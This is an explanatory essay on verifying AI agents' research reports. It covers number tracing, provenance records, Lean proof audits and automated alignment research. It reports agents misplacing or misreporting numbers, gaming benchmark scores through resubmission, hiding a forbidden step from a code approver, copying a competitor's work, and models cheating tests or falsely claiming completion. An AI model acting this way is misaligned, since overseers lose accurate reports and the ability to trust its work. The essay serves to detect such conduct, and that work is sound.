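Both tests catch slips in copying, rounding and arithmetic. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024) criticizes the tool but accepts that mistakes in transferring numbers are probably the most common cause of inconsistent results. One of statcheck's developers, writing for the LSE Impact Blog (2018), also attributed most of the errors to innocent copying and pasting.

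An agent's script can write numbers straight into the report, which prevents copying errors, but the agent can still choose the wrong number. Suppose the 85% refusal rate in the earlier chatbot example came from a run on an easier set of 200 requests, while the run described in the report gave 75%. The 85% would pass GRIM, since 170 of 200 is possible. If the script also computed a p-value from the wrong run, it would pass statcheck because it would match the test statistic from the same run. Statcheck may not find any results to check in machine-learning papers anyway, since few journals outside psychology use the format it looks for.

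The tests are still worth running because they take almost no effort. If a percentage in an agent's report is impossible for the stated sample size, one of the two is wrong, and the percentage was altered or did not come from the run described.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in papers that agents wrote for a benchmark called Into the Unknown. The benchmark gives an agent a recent paper in a field such as quantum computing, plasma physics or materials science and asks for a follow-up paper. The agent chooses a direction, runs experiments and submits the paper with its whole working folder. Nine agents attempted 15 tasks each, for a total of 135 submissions.

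A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, judged every submission four times in three stages: research integrity, completeness and scientific quality. Only 21 submissions passed the integrity stage, and none passed all three. Of the 21, 11 came from an agent running Astra itself, six from one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and four from one running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. None came from the other six agents.

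The judge's detailed verdicts suggest that such failures, often described as fabrication, are mostly mismatches between the paper and the work. Criteria that compare the two failed most often. The code did not match the paper's description in 52% of the verdicts on that point, and numbers were not traceable in 38%. Criteria aimed at cheating, such as typed-in results or borrowed code, failed about 1% of the time. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds where the agent had run nine.

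Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. After setting aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, they could trace 158 of the remaining 211 to the result that the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and six did not appear anywhere in support of the claim. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers came from the wrong source, a share they put at 81% after adjusting for the way they had sampled.

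The table shows some of the wrong-source numbers.

| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of the error in a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline it was competing with |
| An average over three seeds | The value from one seed, or a different type of error |
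| An error of 0.144 for the control condition | The error of another experimental condition |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Mistaking the baseline's score for the new method's can reverse a paper's conclusion, and the number will look entirely normal.

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In this study, that test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because a large project contains so many values that almost any number matches one of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed this by shifting the last decimal place of reported numbers by seven, which guaranteed that they were wrong. The search still found a match for 88% of the shifted numbers.

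That 88% also weakens the finding that agents mostly misplace real numbers. Even if an agent had invented every unsupported number, most would have matched something in the files by chance, and a checker would have classed them as misplaced. The chance rate for invented numbers may be lower, because the shifted numbers lie close to real results. The individual examples are better evidence than the percentage. A baseline's fidelity, given to four decimals, is unlikely to match the reported one by accident, but the match for 1.57 seconds may well be a coincidence. The cause matters because better record-keeping prevents misplaced numbers but does less about invented ones. The six missing numbers don't prove invention either, since some were quotations from earlier papers and others were probably calculations the agent made while writing and never saved.

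Two of the study's authors labelled the numbers. They agreed on 45 of the 48 that both labelled, after one had revised four labels that broke their written rules. That author also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first answers. Fifteen labels stayed the same and the other five all moved towards "wrong source", so the true number of errors may be somewhat higher. All of these results come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences.

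### A checker that looks for the source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tests whether a reported number belongs to the result the paper describes. It contains no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. For each number in the paper, it collects the surrounding words or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It then finds every matching value in the agent's result files, allowing for rounding, and compares the collected words with the names and file path attached to each value.

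The score is the number of words the two contexts share, divided by √(D × P), where D is the number of distinct words across both contexts and P is the number of words in the paper's context. For example, if the paper's context has eight words, the file entry's has five and they share three, then D is 10 and the score is 3/√(10 × 8), or about 0.34. The program's minimum score is 0.12.

It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If the search finds a source for any of them that scores as well as the real number's source, the match could be luck, and the program does not certify the number.

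In one paper, the program matched the entropy value 0.8749 to 0.87487, which an output file listed as "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any nearby number, and the program certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurs 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it, and the human label was "wrong source".

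Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, the annotators judged 78 (92%) traceable, including 27 of the 29 from submissions set aside until the program's rules were final. However, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the program certifies only 23% of all reported results. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable, 57% in the set-aside submissions and 72% in the others. A low score often had a harmless cause, such as a sentence crowded with several numbers or a result file with uninformative names.

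They also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same evidence that the human annotators had seen. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them wrong-source numbers, while the program accepted seven. On the 129 numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, the program and the model agreed in accepting 52, of which 51 were traceable. When the program did not certify a number but the model called it traceable, the model was right 80% of the time. That is good enough for deciding which numbers a person should check first, but not for accepting them unchecked.

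Across 99 submissions, the program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers, 63% in Sol's, and 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. Only four of the submissions were Astra's. The program did not find correct numbers more easily in Sol's papers than in the other agents', so the gap probably reflects how well the agents link their numbers to their records.

Opus 5.5 is the odd case. The judge rated its integrity nearly as highly as Sol's, yet the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria to each submission, so it may have checked only a few headline figures that Opus 5.5 had reported correctly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, but it's a good reason to check more than the headline figures in any agent's report.

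### A second judge

The benchmark's pass rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, Astra, had passed six. The two judges disagreed on eight submissions, and Opus 5.5 passed seven of those.

Each judge was consistent when it regraded the same submission, so the difference between the judges is not just noise. A reader who tested only one AI judge by running it twice might wrongly take its stable verdicts to be correct. Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents' papers cleanest, which eases the worry that Astra was favouring its own company's models. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to show that this was more than chance. No human experts settled the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was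 closer to the truth.

### Linking every number to a run

People can avoid most of this tracing by recording the links between a report and its files as they work. Palisade, an organisation that builds demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public, does this for its own research. *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (Volkov, 2025) describes the system, using the group's study of AI agents that hacked a chess game as an example.

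An outside service records every exchange with the language models, so the researchers cannot alter the records later. They store all the experiment's data, including every version of the scoring, with the code in a repo, a shared folder that tracks every change. Volkov's rule is "If it's not in the repo, it's not in the paper". Software automatically rebuilds the charts and the paper from the repo, so no figure depends on a change that exists only on someone's laptop. A reader can trace a number in a chart, such as 13%, back to the AI judge or human scorers who produced it, and from there to the recorded exchanges.

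Volkov says that a critic who had attacked the group's work publicly withdrew the claim after seeing the data. He gives no error rates, so his account shows that a small research group can work this way but not how many mistakes it prevents.

The same arrangement suits an agent, with a few additions:

1. The agent gives every run its own folder, containing the code version, settings, random seed, log and results. It deletes nothing, including failed runs and runs that the report leaves out.
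2. Software that the agent cannot change makes the record, or copies it as the agent works.
3. Result files use descriptive names, such as "refusal rate, after training, seed 3", so that a person or a program can tell what each value is.
4. A script inserts each number into the report from a result file and keeps a link to the run.
5. A program checks the links and certifies what it can, and a person examines everything else.

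The unreported runs are included to expose selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each data set, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Every reported number was traceable, so a checker could discover the selection only by seeing how many other runs there were.

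The script can still fetch a value from the wrong run. Many of the benchmark's agents inserted numbers automatically, and their papers still contained numbers from the wrong source. With a stored link, though, the checker doesn't have to guess the source. The person or program can open the named run and compare its settings with the sentence in the report.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that an ordinary log of the agent's actions is not enough for this. A log can show that the agent ran 40 experiments without showing which one supports a particular sentence. They propose measuring reports by provenance coverage and provenance soundness, roughly how many claims have a link to evidence and how many of those links support the claim. A manager could ask for both figures with every report, because coverage alone is easy to raise by attaching links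 carelessly.

The checker also needs to compare the report's description of the method with the logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program ignores whole numbers, because most are counts or dates, so it would miss both the 320 passes reported as 400 and the nine seeds reported as ten. Rasheed and colleagues mention a paper by the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. The plan was to test several settings of a validation procedure. Later code changes left only one, but the paper still described the broader test. A short script can compare the settings in the report with those in the run folder, if the agent lists both in the same form.

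### What to do with numbers that nobody can certify

Sometimes the report arrives without links after the agent has finished its work. If a program like the one in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study performed the same way on a report containing 100 numbers, it would certify about 23, of which one or two would be wrong. Of the remaining 77, between 44 and 55 would be correctly sourced and between 22 and 33 would not. Rejecting all 77 would discard more good numbers than bad ones, while accepting them all would let through nearly all the errors.

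The uncertified numbers go to a person, who should treat them as unchecked. Checking 77 numbers at three minutes each would take nearly four hours, so it makes sense to begin with those that affect the decision. For each one, the person looks for the value in the files and checks whether it comes from the experiment, metric and run that the sentence describes. If it comes from somewhere else, the person replaces it with the right value and rechecks the sentence's claim. If it isn't in the files, the agent can recompute it in a new run and save the result.

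A number that passes can still come from a badly designed experiment, and whether it supports the report's conclusion needs a separate judgment.

### What complete files make possible

People who check human research have rarely had this much material. Brown and Heathers had to ask for data, and 12 of the 21 authors they wrote to never provided enough to check. Statcheck can show that a p-value and a test statistic disagree, but without the data nobody can tell which is wrong. In an example from Nuijten and colleagues, an author mistypes a test statistic of 12.03 as 1.203, and the p-value beside it is correct, though a reader would naturally suspect the p-value first.

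Someone who commissions work from an agent can require in advance that all the files arrive with the report. A human researcher might reasonably object to a recording of every command and abandoned attempt, but an agent can be configured to keep one. The person who commissioned the work can then check where a number came from as well as whether it is possible, which few readers of human papers could do.

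Complete files can also be too large to use. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not check 33 of the 135 submissions, nearly always because the files exceeded the team's storage or the program ran out of time. A short summary file for each run, separate from the raw output, would make such projects much easier to check, and the agent can write one when the run ends.

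## Judging conclusions that no automatic check can settle

An agent's report can draw a conclusion that does not follow from its results, even if the code runs and every number comes from the right run. How much a program can help check the conclusion depends on the subject. Programs can help most in mathematics, where they can check the whole argument.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from a few standard axioms, barring a bug in Lean itself. The reader does not have to trust the author, and the number of attempts the author needed does not matter the way it would with an imperfect check. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes the principle that an untrusted program can search for the proof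 as long as a small trusted one checks it. A mistake in the search can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

OpenAI's model translated every argument in the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) into Lean. On October 6 the company published 722 more manuscripts on 372 groups of results. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some of the results without Lean versions could be faulty.

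Less than 24 hours later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *‘Give this paper a good review’*. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. The company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them.

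Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is a small share, but it covers only problems that had already been found, and few people had read the papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that have no Lean version. Those need an ordinary referee, and the writing can make the referee's job very hard. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the collection and couldn't make sense of the paper.

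Lean does not check whether a result is new, either. Scientific American reported that one of OpenAI's August results was less original than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The theorem is still true, but judging whether it is a breakthrough requires someone who knows the literature.

### When the formal statement and the paper differ

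Lean checks the formal version of a theorem, so someone has to confirm that this version matches the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily the two can differ. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean file as confirmation of the original argument would have accepted a wrong proof.

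The same thing can happen in serious work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time, and published a Lean version alongside the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function using those of another, and needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different formulas and different arguments for them.

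Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they conclude that it still needs the same peer review as any other. The code is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives.

The cause is the same as with other checks that a system can attempt repeatedly. The AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards keeping the author's argument. If the argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing it. Retrying cannot get a false theorem past Lean, but it can widen the difference between what the paper says and what Lean has checked.

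A mismatch in the theorem itself is more damaging. Lean gives default values to some undefined things, such as 0 for the lower limit of an empty set of numbers. Suppose a paper claims that the smallest solution of an equation is less than 5, but the equation has no solutions. A careless translation could turn this into the claim that 0 is less than 5, which Lean would accept. Eigner and colleagues also mention a project in which AI systems translated 26 textbooks into Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning, but many of the formal statements were still wrong.

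Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can correctly resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, a problem that is in general harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result concerns the worst case, so a person or a program can still get a particular translation right. When the researchers asked Astra to compare the Navier–Stokes lemma with its Lean version, it reported the mismatch in under four minutes. But their question named the lemma and suggested that something was wrong with it, so the episode is weaker evidence about what Astra would find unprompted.

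### The fidelity audit

Eigner and colleagues turned this analysis into a procedure they call a fidelity audit. They separate the claim (what the author wrote), the artefact (the theorem, script or simulation that a tool runs) and the verdict (what the tool returns). A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, and the audit examines whether the artefact tests the claim.

The audit begins with the claim in the author's own words, including its assumptions and every reading that an ambiguous phrase allows. Nobody may change this text without a person's approval. The auditor, which can be an AI system, works from this text, the paper and the final code, without the notes of whoever wrote the code. It matches each claim to the code that is supposed to test it and looks for technical traps such as unfinished steps and default values. It also translates the code literally into a sentence,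 such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only".

The auditor then runs perturbation tests, changing one assumption, constant or data item and running the check again. If the claim depends on that item but the check still passes, the code was not using it. The auditor grades and logs every mismatch, and pauses the audit at any critical one until a person decides what to do. Each claim receives one of five verdicts, and the right-hand column below gives what each one means for a reader.

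| Verdict | What the auditor found | What the reader can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | No difference between the claim and the artefact | The claim |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The claim, though not the written argument |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | Neither, until someone tests the actual claim |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether the two match, for instance because the claim is ambiguous | Nothing, until a person chooses a reading |
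| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | Nothing, though the list of gaps shows where to work |

On the evidence that Bastounis and colleagues give, the main Navier–Stokes theorem would probably receive "proof changed" and the lemma "statement changed".

Eigner and colleagues demonstrate the first stage on the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x of at least 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true only if the author had rounded. Their software detected the ambiguity, split the claim into an exact version and a rounded one, and sent both to three mathematical tools. Two tools refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one, and the third settled neither. Only the author can say whether 0.37 was rounded.

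The audit is a sensible procedure, but Eigner and colleagues did not run it on their demonstration and have not measured how many mismatches it finds or how much time it takes. In their setup, the same AI system writes the code for every tool, the translations back into English and the audit, so it could misread a claim the same way each time. They suggest repeating a sample of the audits with a different model or a human reviewer.

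The procedure carries over easily to experiments, where a script may use a different sample, exclusion rule or statistical test from the one in the report. The harder cases are claims about things no script can measure.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment research has many claims that no automatic check can settle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that such claims could mislead people badly even if no AI agent is trying to deceive anyone. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to make the next one safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then works on its own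 successor.

Their argument starts from the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as writing code for a specified experiment, has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer, for example about what a research paper implies.

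Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can easily recognise a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through despite a lack of evidence. More opinions from physicists trained in the same way would not have exposed the mistake.

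Alignment research needs judgements of this kind because developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to decide how much these proxies reveal about the system the developer wants to deploy.

Even work that looks clear-cut contains such decisions. An agent testing a model for bad behaviour chooses which behaviours to look for, what situation to set up and how to interpret ambiguous replies. Every number it reports can be correct even if the test misses the behaviour that matters.

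Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think that agents' mistakes will be harder to find, mainly because developers train agents on human approval. Suppose raters compare pairs of research reports and an agent learns to write the kind they prefer. The raters always notice a missing control group but rarely notice that the test data resemble the training data. The agent learns to include a control group every time, but it gets little training to make the test data differ from the training data. A reviewer with the same habits as the raters will then usually miss the faults that remain in the report.

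Another reason they give is that agents make mistakes no human colleague would, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the experiment is about. Agents can also produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, and future systems may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

Combining correct results can also introduce errors. Ten papers might each conclude that the next agent is probably not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how such models behave. If that theory is wrong, none of the ten papers supports its conclusion. Someone who treated them as independent evidence would be far too confident.

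Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later work exposes it. This happens fairly reliably in physics and less reliably in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot count on it at all, because later work may expose an overly optimistic assessment only after the developer has deployed a dangerous system.

The point about proxies seems hard to deny, but the point about hidden errors rests more on reasoning than on data. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those figures are good evidence that agents misreport their work on hard tasks, but they don't show that reviewers fail to notice, and the paper concedes that many current errors are easy to catch. Human researchers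 also write to please referees, so agents differ from them in degree, and the paper does not measure how much.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for such tasks. One is to train them on related tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. A person reviewing a finished report can do this too, for example by replacing "Is this model honest?" with "Would a dishonest model have failed this test?" and several similar questions. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, and the reviewer must combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent.

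### Letting a benchmark decide

Anthropic has tested a different approach, giving agents alignment problems that can be scored. In its April 2026 study (Wen and colleagues), agents worked on weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. This problem suits the approach because it has a standard metric, the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovers. Bowkis and colleagues cite the study as an example of how people currently choose the metric and agents optimise it. They expect agents to begin inventing their own metrics, and a flaw in one of those would affect all the research that relies on it.

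*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes the larger test. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for a way to train a small model out of it. Each training run lasted about 30 minutes.

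Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved, so a model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, scored 50%. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Scores of 90%, 90% and 10% average 63% but have a geometric mean of 43%, and a zero on any benchmark makes the combined score zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

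The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the goal instead of doing what the user wants). Chen and colleagues then used a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and for all ten behaviours the top-scoring method beat the untrained model. They also ran open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, which nobody had used to choose between methods. The trained models did better on almost every behaviour and conversation length.

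This is a strong result for artifact checks. The agents could retry freely, but they could not practise on the final tests. These precautions mattered, because when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

The agents sometimes tried to game the score. The PDF version of the paper reports that Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' working sessions and excluded the 2.4%, or about 38, in which they detected cheating. That figure leaves out any cheating they missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that approved their code.

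### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had written about at least one of the behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. The researchers turned the ideas into code and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero once the researchers checked for damage to the model's general abilities.

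Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents saw their scores and tried again, while the people submitted an idea without learning its score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per behaviour, against about four human ideas, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The experiment therefore can't show how experienced researchers would have done with the same feedback.

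In the study, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 at $4 an hour each, excluding computing hardware, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, so on problems like these a person's time may be better spent choosing the benchmarks than suggesting ideas.

Choosing benchmarks is a fuzzy task, because a person has to decide whether a model's score on deception benchmarks reflects how deceptive it is. Chen and colleagues also had an agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model's alignment scores came close to the released model's. The researchers warn that this finding covers only the ten behaviours they measured and does not directly apply to overall alignment.

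### How much alignment research resembles ordinary science

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues about a large part of the field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, a metric shows whether the work succeeded. Normal science has no single metric, but researchers share methods that usually bring them to agreement. In conceptual research, such as working out how an AI system far more capable than people might behave, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle disputes. He also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it, a distinction that matters more for deciding which agents to use.

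He replies to the pessimists that much alignment research is empirical, and people can judge it largely as they judge other experiments, by examining the design, asking for controls and repeating the work. An experiment on whether a training method reduces deception in a small model is no stranger than many experiments in psychology or medicine, and the August study supports him on this.

Carlsmith's reply works better for single experiments than for the final assessment. The step from "this method worked on ten behaviours in small models" to "the next system is safe to deploy" is conceptual, however many experiments support it. A reader who accepts both arguments can delegate much of the experimental work to agents and still leave that last step to people.

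### Two attempts to judge whole projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors, who were best placed to judge the results, rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

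Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The original authors had also already answered the question themselves, which may have made them harder to persuade, though it helped them see what was missing. The study is mainly useful as a warning that an agent can complete the clearly defined part of a project without producing a result that experts accept. It also shows how hard this kind of judgement is to get, since few projects have a second team that has just answered the same question.

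Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, tried judging projects while they were still running. Its researchers gave teams of four to six Claude agents a task and a score, and let them work for about 16 hours. Partway through, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and, in the copy, asked the agent what it was trying to achieve. A second model rated, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's stated goal and its behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

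In one project, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts. The human researcher thought the run had gone well, and the scores had climbed steadily. The questioning revealed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another had submitted more than ten near-identical versions to benefit from random variation in the score, much like some of the agents in Anthropic's August study.

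The score failed almost completely in a project where agents collected evidence for a blog post and a language model graded their drafts. The agents discovered that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, so the post had hardly changed after about 150 submissions. Asking them to do proper research instead had little effect because their original instructions told them to maximise the score. In a repeat of this project, the questioning also revealed that some agents whose work the human researcher had dismissed had done real research at times.

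Questioning an agent takes little effort and can expose a problem missing from the final report, but the agent can answer falsely, and a question about its goals may prompt it to give the expected answer. The answers are most useful for deciding which parts of the log a person should read.

### Sorting the claims in a report

Most reports mix claims that a check can settle with claims that it can't, often in the same paragraph. Before deciding how to check a claim, the reader can ask these questions about it:

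1. Can someone name, in advance, a result that would show the claim to be wrong, and a procedure that would find it?
2. Would two competent people who followed that procedure separately reach the same answer?
3. Does the claim stop at what the agent measured, or does it use the measurement as a sign of something else?
4. Has a person confirmed that the code tests the claim as the report words it?

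An artifact check can settle the claim if the answers to the first two questions are yes and the claim stops at the measurement. If the report uses the measurement as a sign of something else, the check settles only the measurement, and someone has to judge the rest. The fourth question applies even when the check can settle the claim, and it is the question Lean users most easily forget.

The earlier example of a chatbot that gets extra training to refuse dangerous requests contains claims of several kinds.

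| Claim in the report | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The script counted 170 refusals in the 200 saved answers | Running the script again |
| The chatbot refused 85% of the 200 requests | Reading the answers against a written definition of a refusal, with two readers for the unclear ones |
| The extra training raised the refusal rate | New requests and new training runs, scored by a method that somebody has checked |
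| The chatbot is now harder to misuse | Judgement about whether the 200 requests resemble what real attackers would try, helped by further tests |
| The chatbot is safe to release | Judgement about all the evidence together |

The reader can ask the agent to divide its conclusions in this way and to write each one as narrowly as the evidence allows. That makes more of the report checkable, but a reader deciding about a release still needs an answer to the broader question. For the last two claims, the agent should also state the assumption that connects the measurement to the conclusion, which here is that attackers will send requests like the 200 in the test. Someone who knows how people attack chatbots can judge that assumption without reading the code, preferably before seeing the result.

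## Qualifying the agent in place of training records and credentials

When a conclusion depends on judgement, readers often judge it by who reached it. A doctorate and a few years of supervised work suggest that a researcher knows the methods, and a course in research integrity is supposed to make misconduct less likely. An agent has none of these, and how much that matters depends on how well they work for human researchers.

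### What integrity training changes

In *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching*, Crean, Gordijn and Kearns (2024) reviewed 86 publications, found by searching titles in two large databases and following up references. They recorded any claims the publications made about four stages of ethical decision-making, and found such claims in 44.

| Stage | Publications claiming that teaching improves it | Publications claiming that it does not |
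|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the problem | 36 | 2 |
| Reasoning about it | 11 | 4 |
| Motivation to do the right thing | 6 | 3 |
| Action | 13 | 8 |

The last row matters most, but its 13 and eight are counts of claims, and several claims may rest on the same data because Crean and colleagues counted a claim as supported if the publication cited someone else's study or review. They also did not estimate the size of any improvement. Most of the studies asked people to report their own behaviour, and only three of the publications mentioned observing it. Such reports can mean little. In one survey in the review, 93% of the participants believed that they were honest and trustworthy, and 73% admitted that they had recently lied or cheated.

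In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health require integrity training for the researchers they fund. After two decades of this training, *How do researchers acquire and develop notions of research integrity?* still describes the evidence that it changes behaviour as inconsistent and weak. Hofmann, Thoresen and Holm (2023) reached the conclusion in their title, *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter*, by comparing questionnaire answers from people who received doctorates from the University of Oslo's medical faculty in 2019 with those of first-year candidates. Only 94 of the 186 doctoral graduates they contacted replied.

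Misconduct is rare and hidden, so studies of this kind could easily miss a real benefit. Still, a reader who trusts a result because its author took an integrity course relies on an effect that nobody has clearly demonstrated. Degrees do give evidence of competence, because examinations and supervised projects test it directly. The user of an agent mainly has to replace that evidence.

An agent's conduct may even be easier to study than a person's. Alizadeh and colleagues reran the same tasks with one added instruction and found that it made Codex less likely to admit that a task was impossible. A university can't measure a course's effect on its students this way.

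### The parts of a qualification

Qualification means documented evidence, obtained before anyone relies on the work, that a person or system is fit for a stated task. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), a commentary on drug manufacturing, uses the example of a sterile production line. To qualify a line, operators carry out the whole procedure with a nutrient medium in place of the drug. The simulation tests the room, the process and the people together, and one operator's poor technique can make it fail. Drapeau thinks companies should treat AI the same way, qualifying a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassessing if any of these changes.

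The task has to be defined narrowly enough that the agent could fail it. Drapeau contrasts using a model to find and summarise similar cases in records of past manufacturing problems with using the same model and records to determine the probable cause of a new problem. Success at finding cases is no evidence that the model can determine causes. Similarly, in research, fitting a specified regression and reporting the coefficients is a different task from deciding whether the treatment works.

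*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed proposal, written for banks. It describes a document that makes a limited claim about one agent as a bank uses it. The claim covers how much the agent does on its own, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. The document also lists pass-or-fail conditions, called floors, and the changes that would void it. Failing a safety floor blocks the document even if the agent's average performance is high. The proposal is a working draft and reports no results from use, but the document's form suits research well.

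Evidence that an agent is qualified comes from testing it on unseen problems with known answers. Published problems are a poor choice because a user who did not train the model cannot confirm that the problems were absent from its training data. A research team can usually build better ones from its own unpublished projects.

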